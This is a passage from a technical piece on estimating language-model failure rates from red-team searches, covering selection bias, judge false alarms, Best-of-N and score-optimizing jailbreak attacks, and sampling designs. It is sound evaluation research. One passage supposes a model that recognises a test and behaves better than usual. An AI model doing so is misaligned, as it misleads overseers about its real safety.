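Selection bias makes a search's hit rate a poor estimate of the model's failure rate, because the tester chooses prompts that are likely to fail. In the example pool, a search that uses all 500 queries in the cluster has a hit rate of 32%, which is 16 times the pool's failure rate.

Dividing the 160 failures found by the 10,000 prompts in the pool gives 1.6%. This is much closer to the true rate, but it is a lower limit because it counts every untested prompt as a pass, and so misses the 40 failures outside the cluster. The upper limit is 96.6%, since as far as the tester knows, all 9,500 untested prompts could fail. Without further assumptions, the search results fit any failure rate between these limits.

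In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, only the 0.8% hit rate of random choice estimates the failure rate of the largest pool. Dividing the failures found by pool search by the pool's million prompts gives 0.2%, which is far too low. The hit rate of search with editing does not describe the pool, because most of the edited prompts were never in it.

### Why the missing prompts stay missing

Weighted estimates such as LURE cannot repair this, because a prompt with no chance of selection never appears in the results.

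A second pool could be identical inside the cluster but have 4,000 failures outside it. A search that never leaves the cluster would produce the same results in both pools. Any formula that uses only those results must give the same estimate for both, although the true failure rates are 2% and 41.6%.

Kaur applies this argument to tests that find no failures. A clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on the failure rate for another set unless the tester has some reason to link the two. All the failures could be among prompts that users often send but the test rarely includes. To see how much such sets can differ, Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The average similarity was 0.18 to 0.19 among the benchmark prompts, but less than 0.06 between benchmark prompts and user queries. This comparison covers only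 ordinary use. The benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public record of real attacks to check this against.

The surrogate makes a prediction for every prompt, so a tester could average its predictions over the whole pool. Bayes' rule needs no correction for how the tester chose the queries, provided the prior and the statistical model are right. But for prompts unlike any tested so far, a Gaussian process returns its starting assumptions, the constant mean $m$ and the standard deviation $s_0$.

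With the values from the earlier worked example ($m = -0.5$ and $s_0 = 0.4$), every distant prompt has about an 11% chance of failing, and the tester would expect about 1,000 failures outside the cluster. With $m = -1$, the chance is 0.6% and the expected number is 59. The true number is 40, but the results inside the cluster don't show which value of $m$ suits the rest of the pool. Fitting $m$ to the results may not help, because most of them come from prompts the search picked because they looked likely to fail, which can easily make the fitted mean too high.

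Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, recalls an argument by Rushby about why such extrapolation is risky. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, but two nearly identical inputs to a program can produce completely different results. A Gaussian process assumes a form of continuity, in which similar prompts get similar scores. New queries test this assumption only in the region being searched.

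### When a search finds nothing

Random sampling gives a simple answer when no query fails. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ random queries all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 500 random queries without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.6%.

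The formula assumes that every query has a chance $p$ of failing, which is not true of queries that a tester or a program has chosen. Suppose a tester suspects that the model gives bad medical advice and uses the whole budget on 500 medical prompts. If these prompts lie outside the cluster and include none of the scattered failures, all 500 will pass. The rule of three would then put the failure rate below 0.6% when it is 2%.

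The limit would still hold if each chosen query were at least as likely to fail as a random one. A good search chooses queries that are far more likely to fail, so finding nothing is stronger evidence of safety than a random sample with no failures. But a poor search can also find nothing when the model is unsafe, so the tester needs separate evidence that the search can find failures when they exist.

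Near-copies among the prompts also weaken the evidence from a test that finds no failures, even if the tester fixed the list of prompts in advance. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is now the number of prompts in each family of variants and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 500 prompts provide about as much information as 263 unrelated ones. The rule of three would then give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.1% instead of 0.6%. Kaur regards this correction as a rough guide and recommends using a statistical model of the families to calculate the final interval.

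### How much a clean result should change a tester's mind

Kaur measures the evidence in a clean result by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the model fails at a rate $p$. Under the other, it is safer and fails at a lower rate $rp$. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is the probability of seeing no failures under the riskier hypothesis, divided by the same probability under the safer one:

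$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n.$$

Multiplying the tester's prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

If the safer model fails half as often ($r = 0.5$) and the test has $n = 520$ prompts, the size of AdvBench, then a riskier rate of 1% gives a clean result a likelihood ratio of 0.07. A tester who began with even odds would give the riskier hypothesis a probability of about 7% after seeing that result. If the riskier rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts will often pass all 520, so a clean result is weak evidence that the model is the safer one.

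For exactly one failure, the corresponding ratio is

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n-1}.$$

The table gives the strength of both results in *bits*. Each bit doubles or halves the odds, so two bits change them by a factor of four.

| Riskier failure rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 | What one failure supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.78 bits | 2.77 bits | The safer hypothesis |
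| 0.5% | 1.88 bits | 0.88 bits | The safer hypothesis |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits | 0.63 bits | The riskier hypothesis |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits | 0.96 bits | The riskier hypothesis |

The two results are equally strong when the riskier rate is approximately

$$p^{\times} = \frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)},$$

which is 0.13% here. Below this crossing point, one failure outweighs a clean sheet. Above it, the clean sheet is the stronger evidence, which Kaur offers as a reply to people who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless.

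Suppose the safer model fails half as often as the riskier one. Once the riskier rate is above about 0.27%, a single failure in 520 prompts also supports the safer hypothesis, because the riskier model would probably have failed more than once. In that range, the comparison shows only that finding no failures is stronger evidence of safety than finding one. If the safer model failed a tenth as often instead, this threshold would be about 0.25%.

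How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator should require enough prompts without a failure to change the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts if the riskier rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, so these suites are much more useful for common failures than for rare ones.

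### Counting campaigns instead of prompts

These formulas treat the prompts as independent trials, but the queries in an adaptive search are not independent. Kaur therefore counts the whole search, or *campaign*, as one trial. By this count, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last reply, has run one trial, and so has a Bayesian search with 500 queries. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no knowledge of what the first campaign found.

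Let $q_1$ be the probability that a campaign finds a failure if the model is risky, and $q_0$ the probability that it finds one if the model is acceptable. A campaign that finds nothing is worth

$$\kappa = \left|\log_2 \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right| \text{ bits.}$$

If a search campaign has probability $q_1 = 0.9$ of finding a failure in a risky model and $q_0 = 0.1$ in an acceptable one, a campaign that finds no failures is nine times as likely with the acceptable model. That is 3.17 bits of evidence. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide as much evidence if the risky model's failure rate were 0.1%. If both probabilities are 0.9, the campaign's result provides no evidence, because the campaign is equally likely to find a failure in either model.

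This is why Kaur considers attack success the wrong measure of a campaign's value as evidence. A campaign with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.85$ has the same success rate against risky models as the one worth 3.17 bits, but five clean runs of it together are worth only 2.92 bits. Finding a failure with it is even less informative, since $0.9/0.85$ is about 1.06, or 0.08 bits. (A tester who wants examples to repair may still find such a campaign very useful.)

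To estimate $q_1$, the tester needs a *positive control*, a model known to have the problem. For a Bayesian search, this could be an earlier version of the target model with a known cluster of failures. The tester would run the search on that version several times and count how often the search found the cluster. A few runs give only a rough estimate. If nine out of ten succeed, the exact 95% interval for $q_1$ is 55% to 99.7%. With $q_0$ at 0.1, a clean campaign could provide anywhere from 1 to 8.5 bits of evidence.

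Estimating $q_0$ is harder, because it requires a model the tester already knows to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit on $q_0$ when an estimate is impossible, since this understates the evidence. If the target model recognizes the test and behaves better than usual, the search will be less effective against it than against the control, and finding no failures will be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

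Kaur admits other limits. The mathematics is elementary, and its core goes back to a 1983 medical paper. The failure rates in the examples are assumed, and the values of $q_1$ and $q_0$ are illustrations rather than data from a real campaign. The conclusion that no feasible test can certify that failures are very rare assumes a cap on the number of roughly independent trials. An adaptive method whose required effort grew more slowly as failures became rarer would change that conclusion, and Kaur says the most important open question about the result is whether such a method exists. There is also no worked-out rule for combining different kinds of evidence, such as a clean benchmark and a study of the model's internal workings.

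### Estimating how many kinds of failure remain

A red team may care less about the overall failure rate than about whether it has missed a whole kind of failure. Software testers have the same worry about *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts the methods ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In fuzzing, a "species" is a type of program behaviour, such as the path an input takes through the code, and a crash counts as a separate type.

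The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next input will show a new type of behaviour is

$$\frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs so far and $f_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once. To see why, pick any of the $n$ inputs and imagine that it had come last. It would have shown a new type only if no other input had shown the same one, and this is true of $f_1$ of the inputs. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, their order makes no difference, so the next input should show a new type about as often.

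Böhme fuzzed an image-processing program for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, which puts the chance that the next input would take a new path at about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, that chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The program had not crashed, so any crash would have counted as a new path, and the estimate was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash. The limit covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate and, as Böhme stresses, only errors that the tester's tools can recognize.

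The estimate works well for a random sample from the example pool. The cluster counts as one type of failure, and each scattered failure counts as its own type. A random sample of 500 contains, on average, eight failures from the cluster and two scattered ones. The estimated chance that the next prompt reveals a new type is then $2/500 = 0.4\%$. This is correct, because 38 of the 9,500 untested prompts would reveal a new type.

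A search that stays in the cluster finds one type of failure 160 times and no type exactly once, so its Good–Turing estimate is zero, even though 40 types remain undiscovered. A search that rewards variety can make the estimate too high. If it found several failures in the cluster and 20 of the scattered ones in 500 queries, the estimate would be 4%, but only 0.2% of the untested prompts would reveal a new type.

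Many fuzzers are adaptive in a similar way. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and generates variations of it. This changes the chance of reaching each part of the program, so the inputs no longer come from one distribution. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) calls the resulting error *adaptive bias* and notes that it can make estimates too high or too low.

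Researchers have become more worried about this bias. In 2018, Böhme tested the estimates on six programs with an adaptive fuzzer and found the errors reasonably small. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found that estimates designed for random fuzzing "systematically and substantially" understate the risk in adaptive campaigns. The chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer learns, so early results understate how likely the fuzzer is to find it later. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level may need a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

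The existing corrections are not yet reliable. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested three of them on adaptive campaigns with eight programs. One counts only the types seen once since the fuzzer last kept a new input, and its estimates were at least 100 times too low for every program. The other two make a separate estimate for each input the fuzzer has kept and then combine them. Their combined estimates were usually too high, typically by a factor of 10 to 100.

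Lee and Böhme also found that the usual estimate tends to be too high in random fuzzing, because one input can reach many new pieces of code at once. In their illustration, the 100th input raises the number of pieces seen only once from 4 to 1,021, which makes the estimated probability 10.21, even though a probability can't exceed 1. They instead count the inputs that reach at least one such piece, which gives 3 out of 100. If one output can contain several types of failure, a red team should likewise count the outputs that contain at least one type seen only once.

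A Bayesian search is probably a harder case than adaptive fuzzing because it can change how it chooses prompts after every batch, even when it has found nothing new. A tester who wants a Good–Turing estimate should calculate it only from prompts chosen at random, not by the search.

### How a search collects the judge's mistakes

So far, the judge has made no errors. Suppose instead that a model fails on 0.1% of prompts and that the judge catches every failure but also flags 1% of harmless outputs. Among 100,000 random outputs, the judge will flag 100 real failures and 999 harmless outputs. Only about 9% of the flagged outputs are real failures, and the apparent failure rate is 1.1%, eleven times the true one.

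A search can increase the share of false alarms because it directs queries toward whatever the judge flags, correctly or not. Suppose that the judge in the example pool wrongly flags half of a group of 300 harmless prompts, perhaps because they mention weapons. This group would look like a better place to search than the real cluster, where only 32% of prompts fail. A search that maximizes its hit rate would query all 300 and collect 150 false alarms, then use its other 200 queries in the cluster and find 64 real failures. Only 30% of its flagged outputs would be real failures, compared with about 57% in a random sample from the same pool with the same judge.

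Failures the judge misses are harder to detect than outputs it wrongly flags. If the judge misses a type of failure, the prompts that cause that failure get low scores and the search moves away from them. People who check only the flagged outputs will never see these failures.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how common false alarms can be. The study ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests, and collected 6,642 outputs that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. Human raters judged only 1,437 of these (22%) to be harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs.) The raters were not especially strict, since they counted partial compliance as harmful and did not require the instructions to work.

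The Best-of-N attack sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the output that the judge scores as most harmful, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce a false success. Another attack uses the judge's scores to improve its prompts, so it can find prompts whose harmless outputs the judge scores as harmful, rather than prompts that make the target model fail. The same can happen in a Bayesian search that fits its surrogate to the judge's scores.

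The study concludes that automated judges do only slightly better than a coin flip on attacks like these. This probably understates their accuracy in ordinary use, because the researchers tested four other judges only on outputs that the original judge had already flagged. That leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. But flagged outputs are what a red team reports, so the result is a fair warning about search results.

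*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the success rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are really harmful. In the example with false alarms, the search flagged 214 outputs, a hit rate of 43%. If people checked a random 50 of these and confirmed 15, the estimated precision would be 30% and the corrected hit rate about 13%. The tester has to measure precision on the output of the same search, because a random sample from this pool would give a precision of 57%. The corrected figure is still a hit rate, and it is well above the true failure rate of 2%.

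### Comparing success rates

Developers often compare attack success rates to decide which of two models is safer or which of two attacks is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for this comparison. The first, *conceptual coherence*, is that the population quantities behind the two rates are worth comparing. The second, *measurement validity*, is that each success rate measures the quantity it is supposed to measure. Confidence intervals can't show whether either condition holds, because they only describe random variation.

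One published comparison fails the test of coherence. The reported success rates on requests to a Llama 2 model were 89% for a new attack and 31% for an established one. But the new attack generated 392 outputs for each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the established attack generated one. If each attempt at a request has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

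They also tested simple repetition. They sent 160 plain requests, without any attack, to another Llama 2 model 50 times each at a very high temperature. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attacks had reached 88% on the same model, although with a somewhat different judge. Anyone who proposes an attack that uses many attempts should therefore show that it works better than repeating the plain request equally often.

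The choice of prompts can distort a measured failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly forbidden prompts about political activities in that earlier study. They found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about safety.

Unequal judge errors can also create a difference between two equally safe models. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the judge flags, on average, a share

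$$\text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against both models and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. For one model, the judge catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless outputs, so the reported rate is 46%. For the other, the figures are 90% and 30%, and the reported rate is 60%. Something similar has happened in practice: judges in one study often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

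A tester who knows both error rates can solve the formula for $\alpha$. This works well when successes are common, but not when they are rare. In the earlier example with a true rate of 0.1%, suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs but the tester believes it flags 0.9%. The tester would then estimate a rate of 0.2%, twice the true rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define exactly what they are measuring, make sure the quantities are comparable, check that complying with each prompt would be harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack. Comparing two models with an adaptive search is also difficult because the search may suit one model better than the other. Suppose a second model fails on 400 prompts in the example pool, twice as many as the original model, and these failures are scattered with no pattern. Earlier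 results can't guide the search to more of them, so its hit rate will be about 4%. The original model's failures are mostly in one cluster, so the same search can reach 32% and make the safer model look eight times as bad.

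## Getting both failures and a rate from one budget

A tester can use one query budget both to find failures to fix and to estimate the failure rate. The simplest design splits the budget between the two tasks, while harder designs use the same queries for both.

### Splitting the budget

Suppose the tester uses 400 of the 500 queries for a search and the other 100 for prompts drawn at random from the whole example pool. A search that stays in the cluster finds about 128 failures, and the random sample finds about two more.

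The failure rate has to come from those 100 random queries. Two failures give an estimate of 2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.24% to 7.0%, so the tester can't tell whether the model fails once in 400 prompts or once in 14.

If the random queries come first, they can also serve as the random start of the search. Fitting a surrogate to their results doesn't change how the tester chose them, so the estimate stays valid. A start of 100 random queries still has about a 20% chance of missing every failure in the cluster.

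The tester can instead search first and then draw the 100 random queries from the 9,600 prompts not yet tested. The number of failures among the 400 searched prompts is then known exactly, and only the number among the rest must be estimated. If the search found 128 failures and the sample contains one, the exact interval for the sample is 0.03% to 5.4%, or between 2 and 523 failures among the untested prompts. Adding the 128 and dividing by 10,000 gives 1.3% to 6.5%. The lower limit is much higher than before, but the upper limit is almost the same. The searched failures can be counted exactly because each prompt in the example pool always gives the same result. If the model's outputs varied, the failure probabilities of the searched prompts would be uncertain too.

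### Sampling inside and outside the cluster

A tester who can recognize the cluster can draw random prompts from inside and outside it separately. This is *stratified sampling*, and the groups are *strata*. The estimate weights each group's observed failure rate by the group's share of the pool. Neyman allocation, the classical rule mentioned earlier, divides $n$ queries among the groups as

$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_j N_j S_j}, \qquad S_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)},$$

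where $N_h$ is the number of prompts in group $h$ and $p_h$ is its failure rate. In the example pool, $N_h S_h$ is about 233 for the cluster and 615 for the rest, so 137 queries go inside and 363 outside. They find about 45 failures and estimate the rate to within about 0.7 points. A plain random sample of 500 finds about 10, with a margin of 1.2 points, and would need about 1,300 queries to match the smaller margin.

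The table compares other ways to divide the 500 queries. The margin is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the estimate over many runs. The last column shows how often a run's random queries include none of the 40 scattered failures.

| Design | Failures found | Margin | Runs with no scattered failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 at random | 10 | 1.2 points | 13% |
| 400 search, 100 random from the whole pool | 130 | 2.7 points | 67% |
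| 400 search, 100 random from untested prompts | 129 | 1.6 points | 66% |
| 25 random inside the cluster, 475 outside | 10 | 1.0 points | 13% |
| 137 random inside, 363 outside | 45 | 0.7 points | 21% |
| 250 random inside, 250 outside | 81 | 0.8 points | 34% |
| 400 random inside, 100 outside | 128 | 1.2 points | 65% |

Moving from 137 to 250 queries inside the cluster nearly doubles the number of failures found and makes the rate estimate only a tenth of a point less precise. A tester who values examples could reasonably put more queries in the cluster than Neyman allocation would. But about two thirds of the runs in the bottom row miss every scattered failure. As with sampling in proportion to failure probability, those runs give a rate near 1.6% with far too small a margin of error.

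The same thing happens in a fifth of runs with 137 and 363 queries, so it is safer to calculate an exact interval for each group and add them, weighted by group size. Using 97.5% intervals for the two groups keeps the combined coverage at 95% or more. If 44 prompts fail inside and 2 outside, the combined interval is 1.2% to 4.2%, slightly wider than the 0.96% to 3.65% from a plain random sample with 10 failures. Stratifying brings the estimate closer to the truth on average, but an interval combined this cautiously does not reflect that gain.

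The allocation also depends on failure rates that the tester doesn't know yet. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which studies how people should audit model outputs, notes that this prevents anyone from using the ideal allocation directly. A pilot can supply rough values, but a small one can miss failures. If the tester runs 50 prompts from each group, about four pilots in five will find no failures outside the cluster. The estimated $S_h$ there is then zero, and the formula puts all 400 remaining queries in the cluster.

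Adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass to each group's count prevents this. The estimated rate outside becomes $1/52$, or 1.9%, and 339 of the remaining queries go outside. With the pilot included, the design finds about 37 failures and has a margin of about 0.7 points, so overestimating the rate outside does little harm. *TS-Neyman* (2026) uses Thompson sampling to update the allocation as results arrive.

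Liu and colleagues prove that a stratified estimate is unbiased for any grouping and any allocation that gives each group at least one query. A poorly chosen cluster therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The proof applies to a fixed allocation, so the tester should either leave the pilot out of the estimate or decide its weight in advance.

### Searching first, then sampling with known probabilities

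Often nobody knows where the cluster is, and a surrogate can then replace a hand-drawn boundary. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024) describes a method of this kind developed at Waymo, the self-driving car company.

Their pool was 44,911 short segments of logged driving, each with 32 simulated replays. For every replay they took the smallest time to collision, and the segment's score was the 25th percentile of the 32 values. They set the threshold so that 1% of the segments, about 449, counted as failures. Neural networks reduced each segment to an embedding of 12 numbers, and a Gaussian process predicted the score from the embedding. The prediction gives every segment $x$ a probability $p(x)$ of failing.

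The ideal next test is the one that most reduces the variance of the estimated failure rate, as in active surveying. Calculating that variance involves about a billion pairs of segments, so Sinha and colleagues use an upper bound that needs only one term per segment:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat P) \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i)\,\big(1 - p(x_i)\big).$$

A segment with an even chance of failing adds 0.25 to the sum, and one with a 1% chance adds about 0.01. The acquisition rule picks the segments whose test results should lower the bound most. These tend to resemble many other segments but not the ones already tested. The bound becomes small only when the surrogate separates failures from passes across nearly the whole pool, and its predictions then help with finding failures as well as counting them.

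The method also uses two simulators: one runs all 32 replays, and the other runs only five, which takes 5/32 of the compute but gives a noisier score. The surrogate learns how much noise this adds, and the acquisition rule divides the expected gain from each test by the compute it requires.

The search begins with random tests that cost as much as 20 full ones, followed by two chosen batches that cost 15 each. The surrogate then sets the probabilities for a final sample of about 2,246 segments, five times the number of failures. Each draw selects segment $x$ with a probability $q(x)$ proportional to $p(x)^{2.5}$. After a full test of each segment drawn, the estimated rate is

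$$\hat P = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{y_k}{N\,q(x_k)},$$

where $K$ is the number of draws and $y_k$ is 1 for a failure. This is *importance sampling*, which weights results on the same principle as LURE. If the surrogate wrongly rates a failing segment as safe, that segment has a small chance of selection but a large weight when it does appear. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the surrogate is wrong.

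The table shows the results after the final sample. Relative variance is the variance of the estimate divided by the square of the true rate.

| Method | Share of all failures found | Relative variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | 0.05 | 0.135 |
| Surrogate, random tests, expensive simulator | 0.37 | 0.057 |
| Surrogate, random tests, both simulators | 0.46 | 0.014 |
| Surrogate, chosen tests, expensive simulator | 0.39 | 0.010 |
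| Surrogate, chosen tests, both simulators | 0.51 | 0.009 |

The full method found about 230 failures, compared with about 22 for random sampling, and the relative variance of its rate estimate was about 16 times smaller. The variance comparison overstates the gain because the baseline drew segments according to random, unequal scores, which adds noise that an ordinary random sample doesn't have. An ordinary sample of 2,246 segments would have a relative variance of about 0.044, so the real gain is closer to fivefold. For a true rate of 1%, that still reduces the margin of error from about 0.41 percentage points to 0.18.

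Much of the gain in failures found came from having a surrogate and a simulator that needs little compute. With both simulators, choosing the search tests at random found 46% of the failures, and choosing them carefully found 51%.

The power of 2.5 is surprising, because the square root would be best if the predicted probabilities were accurate. A surrogate fitted to so few tests probably gives safe segments probabilities that are too high, and a large power corrects for this. Sinha and colleagues chose 2.5 by trying several values on data where they knew the true rate. A tester facing a new model could not do this, because the true rate would be unknown.

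Lee and colleagues list three limits of their method: the embeddings have to be small, the score has to be a number rather than a pass or fail, and the final sample doesn't adapt to its own results. A later comparison, *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), found that the method got worse at 170 evaluations on another driving benchmark, and attributes this to Gaussian processes scaling badly. But Lee and colleagues fitted theirs to as many as 1,000 results, so the number of results is probably not the whole explanation.

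In the example pool, a final sample of five times the number of failures would take 1,000 queries, twice the budget. Suppose the tester instead uses 50 random queries and 50 in the cluster to fit the surrogate, then draws 400 prompts by the square-root rule. If the surrogate has learned the two failure rates correctly, this finds about 50 different failures and estimates the overall failure rate with a margin of about 0.9 points. Stratifying gave a slightly smaller margin, but only because that tester already knew where the cluster was.

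### When the sample misses a group of failures

As in active testing, every input that could fail must have some chance of being selected for the estimate to be unbiased. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) states this condition formally. A very small chance satisfies the condition but may be useless in practice.

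In one experiment, Delecki and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pendulum that can fall to the left or the right. An older technique, the cross-entropy method, learned to push the pendulum in only one direction. Its estimates averaged 54% below the true rate, although each trial used 50,000 simulations. Those estimates barely varied from trial to trial, so close agreement between repeated runs does not show that an estimate is right. Their method covered both directions, and its estimates averaged 4% below the true rate.

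In Bayesian safety validation, Moss and colleagues guard against this by dividing the queries equally among three rules. One explores where the surrogate is least certain, another tests the predicted boundary between failures and passes, and the last samples where the surrogate predicts failure. They tried the rules separately and together on an artificial problem with two failure regions, using 90 queries per run.

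| Rules used | Hit rate | Error in the estimated failure probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploration | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary | 41% | 94% |
| Predicted failures | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

Sampling from predicted failures gave by far the highest hit rate, but its estimate of the failure probability was off by more than a fifth. The mixture had less than half that hit rate, and its estimate was about as accurate as that of exploration alone. On the runway detector, the mixture found 571 failures in 999 tests and estimated a failure probability of 0.58%. Random sampling would find about six failures in the same number of tests.

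This method works with pass/fail results, which makes it easier to apply than Waymo's. But for a system that always responds the same way to the same input, such as the runway detector, the estimate comes from the surrogate's predictions over a fine grid of inputs. No weighting corrects errors in those predictions, and the detector's true failure probability is unknown.

*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) criticizes keeping the search and the final sample separate, because the search queries then contribute nothing to the estimate. Its method uses every query both to find failures and to estimate their rate. Each batch comes from a mixture of two distributions, one concentrated where the surrogate predicts failures and the other equal to the real population of inputs. The share drawn from the population starts at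 up to 30% and slowly shrinks. The tester weights each result using the average of all the distributions sampled so far.

They tested this on two artificial functions and two engineering problems, with two to five inputs. For a loaded beam with a failure probability of 0.035%, the estimate was accurate after about 75 evaluations. For a rotating shaft, estimating a failure probability of about 5 in a million took fewer than 100 evaluations. On one of the artificial functions, splitting the budget between fitting a surrogate and estimating the rate gave inaccurate estimates, whatever the split.

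Those numbers are impressive, but the method protects less against a wrong surrogate than it seems to. The final estimate averages the surrogate's predictions over a huge sample and adds a correction from the real results. A Gaussian process without a noise term reproduces the results it was fitted to, so the correction is zero if the tester calculates it from those same results. Comparing each result with the prediction made beforehand would avoid this. The guarantee that the method will find every failure region also applies only if the search runs forever. In the example pool, 75 queries drawn from the whole population would miss all 40 scattered failures about three times in four.

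### What transfers to language models

No published experiment appears to have searched a pool of realistic prompts for harmful outputs from a language model, then used known selection probabilities to estimate the failure rate from the same budget. Two papers from 2026 come close.

Huang and colleagues use the same Gaussian process for their search and for estimating the average score. Their estimates needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to get within 1% of the true score, and often only 1 to 27 inputs. An estimate from so few inputs relies mostly on the results of older models. The proof that it is unbiased assumes that the new model's scores follow the same statistical pattern as the older models' scores. A model that fails in a new way would break that assumption, and the method has no selection probabilities to correct the error. However, the program gives no estimate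 if it finds fewer than three similar older models.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that finds extreme outputs and estimates their probability in the same run. It raises the severity threshold in stages. Suppose the tester samples 100 prompts, keeps the 10 with the most severe outputs, and generates 100 new prompts from the part of the distribution whose outputs are at least as severe as the mildest of those 10. The tester repeats this once, and 30 of the latest 100 prompts reach the target severity. The estimated probability is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.3\%$. Direct sampling would be expected to produce one such prompt in about 330.

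RareTrap worked on ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the severe behaviours were very long and very repetitive outputs, which a program can score exactly. The prompts were token sequences generated from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities do not estimate how often users would see these behaviours.

Other work applies importance sampling to a model's outputs rather than to the choice of prompts. For most harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 importance samples each gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows the problem from the pendulum example in code written by language models. When the samples covered few of the real failures, importance sampling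 gave estimates far below the true rate, or far above it if one rare failure appeared and dominated the total. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate sampling distribution but uses the model's internal representations, which a black-box tester can't see.

Waymo's design needs a numerical score, a useful embedding and a population to weight by. The score is the easiest to supply, since many judges already give one. The main doubt is whether prompts can be embedded usefully, because driving segments were reduced to 12 numbers and nobody has shown that prompts can be. A poor embedding need not ruin the estimate, though. When Berrada and colleagues used surrogates too weak to predict a language model's errors, active testing still did about as well as random sampling. For the population, logged user prompts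 could take the place of logged driving.

A tester could also imitate the low-compute simulator by running a prompt five times during the search and 32 times in the final sample, or by using a fast classifier first and human judges later. But Waymo's final sample was about 45 times as large as its search. For a budget of 500 queries, stratifying is better if the tester can recognize a cluster, and splitting the budget is better otherwise.

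### What to report

Readers can interpret the results of a mixed design only if the report gives them:

- the population, including where the prompts came from and how much weight each one has
- the selection probabilities, or a statement of which queries came from the search and which were random
- the unit of trial, since *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* treats the frequency of failures across responses and the discovery of prompts that sometimes fail as separate objectives
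- the stopping rule, including whether anyone looked at the results before deciding to stop
- the failures by type, with the number that people confirmed
- the interval for the failure rate, and the method used to calculate it

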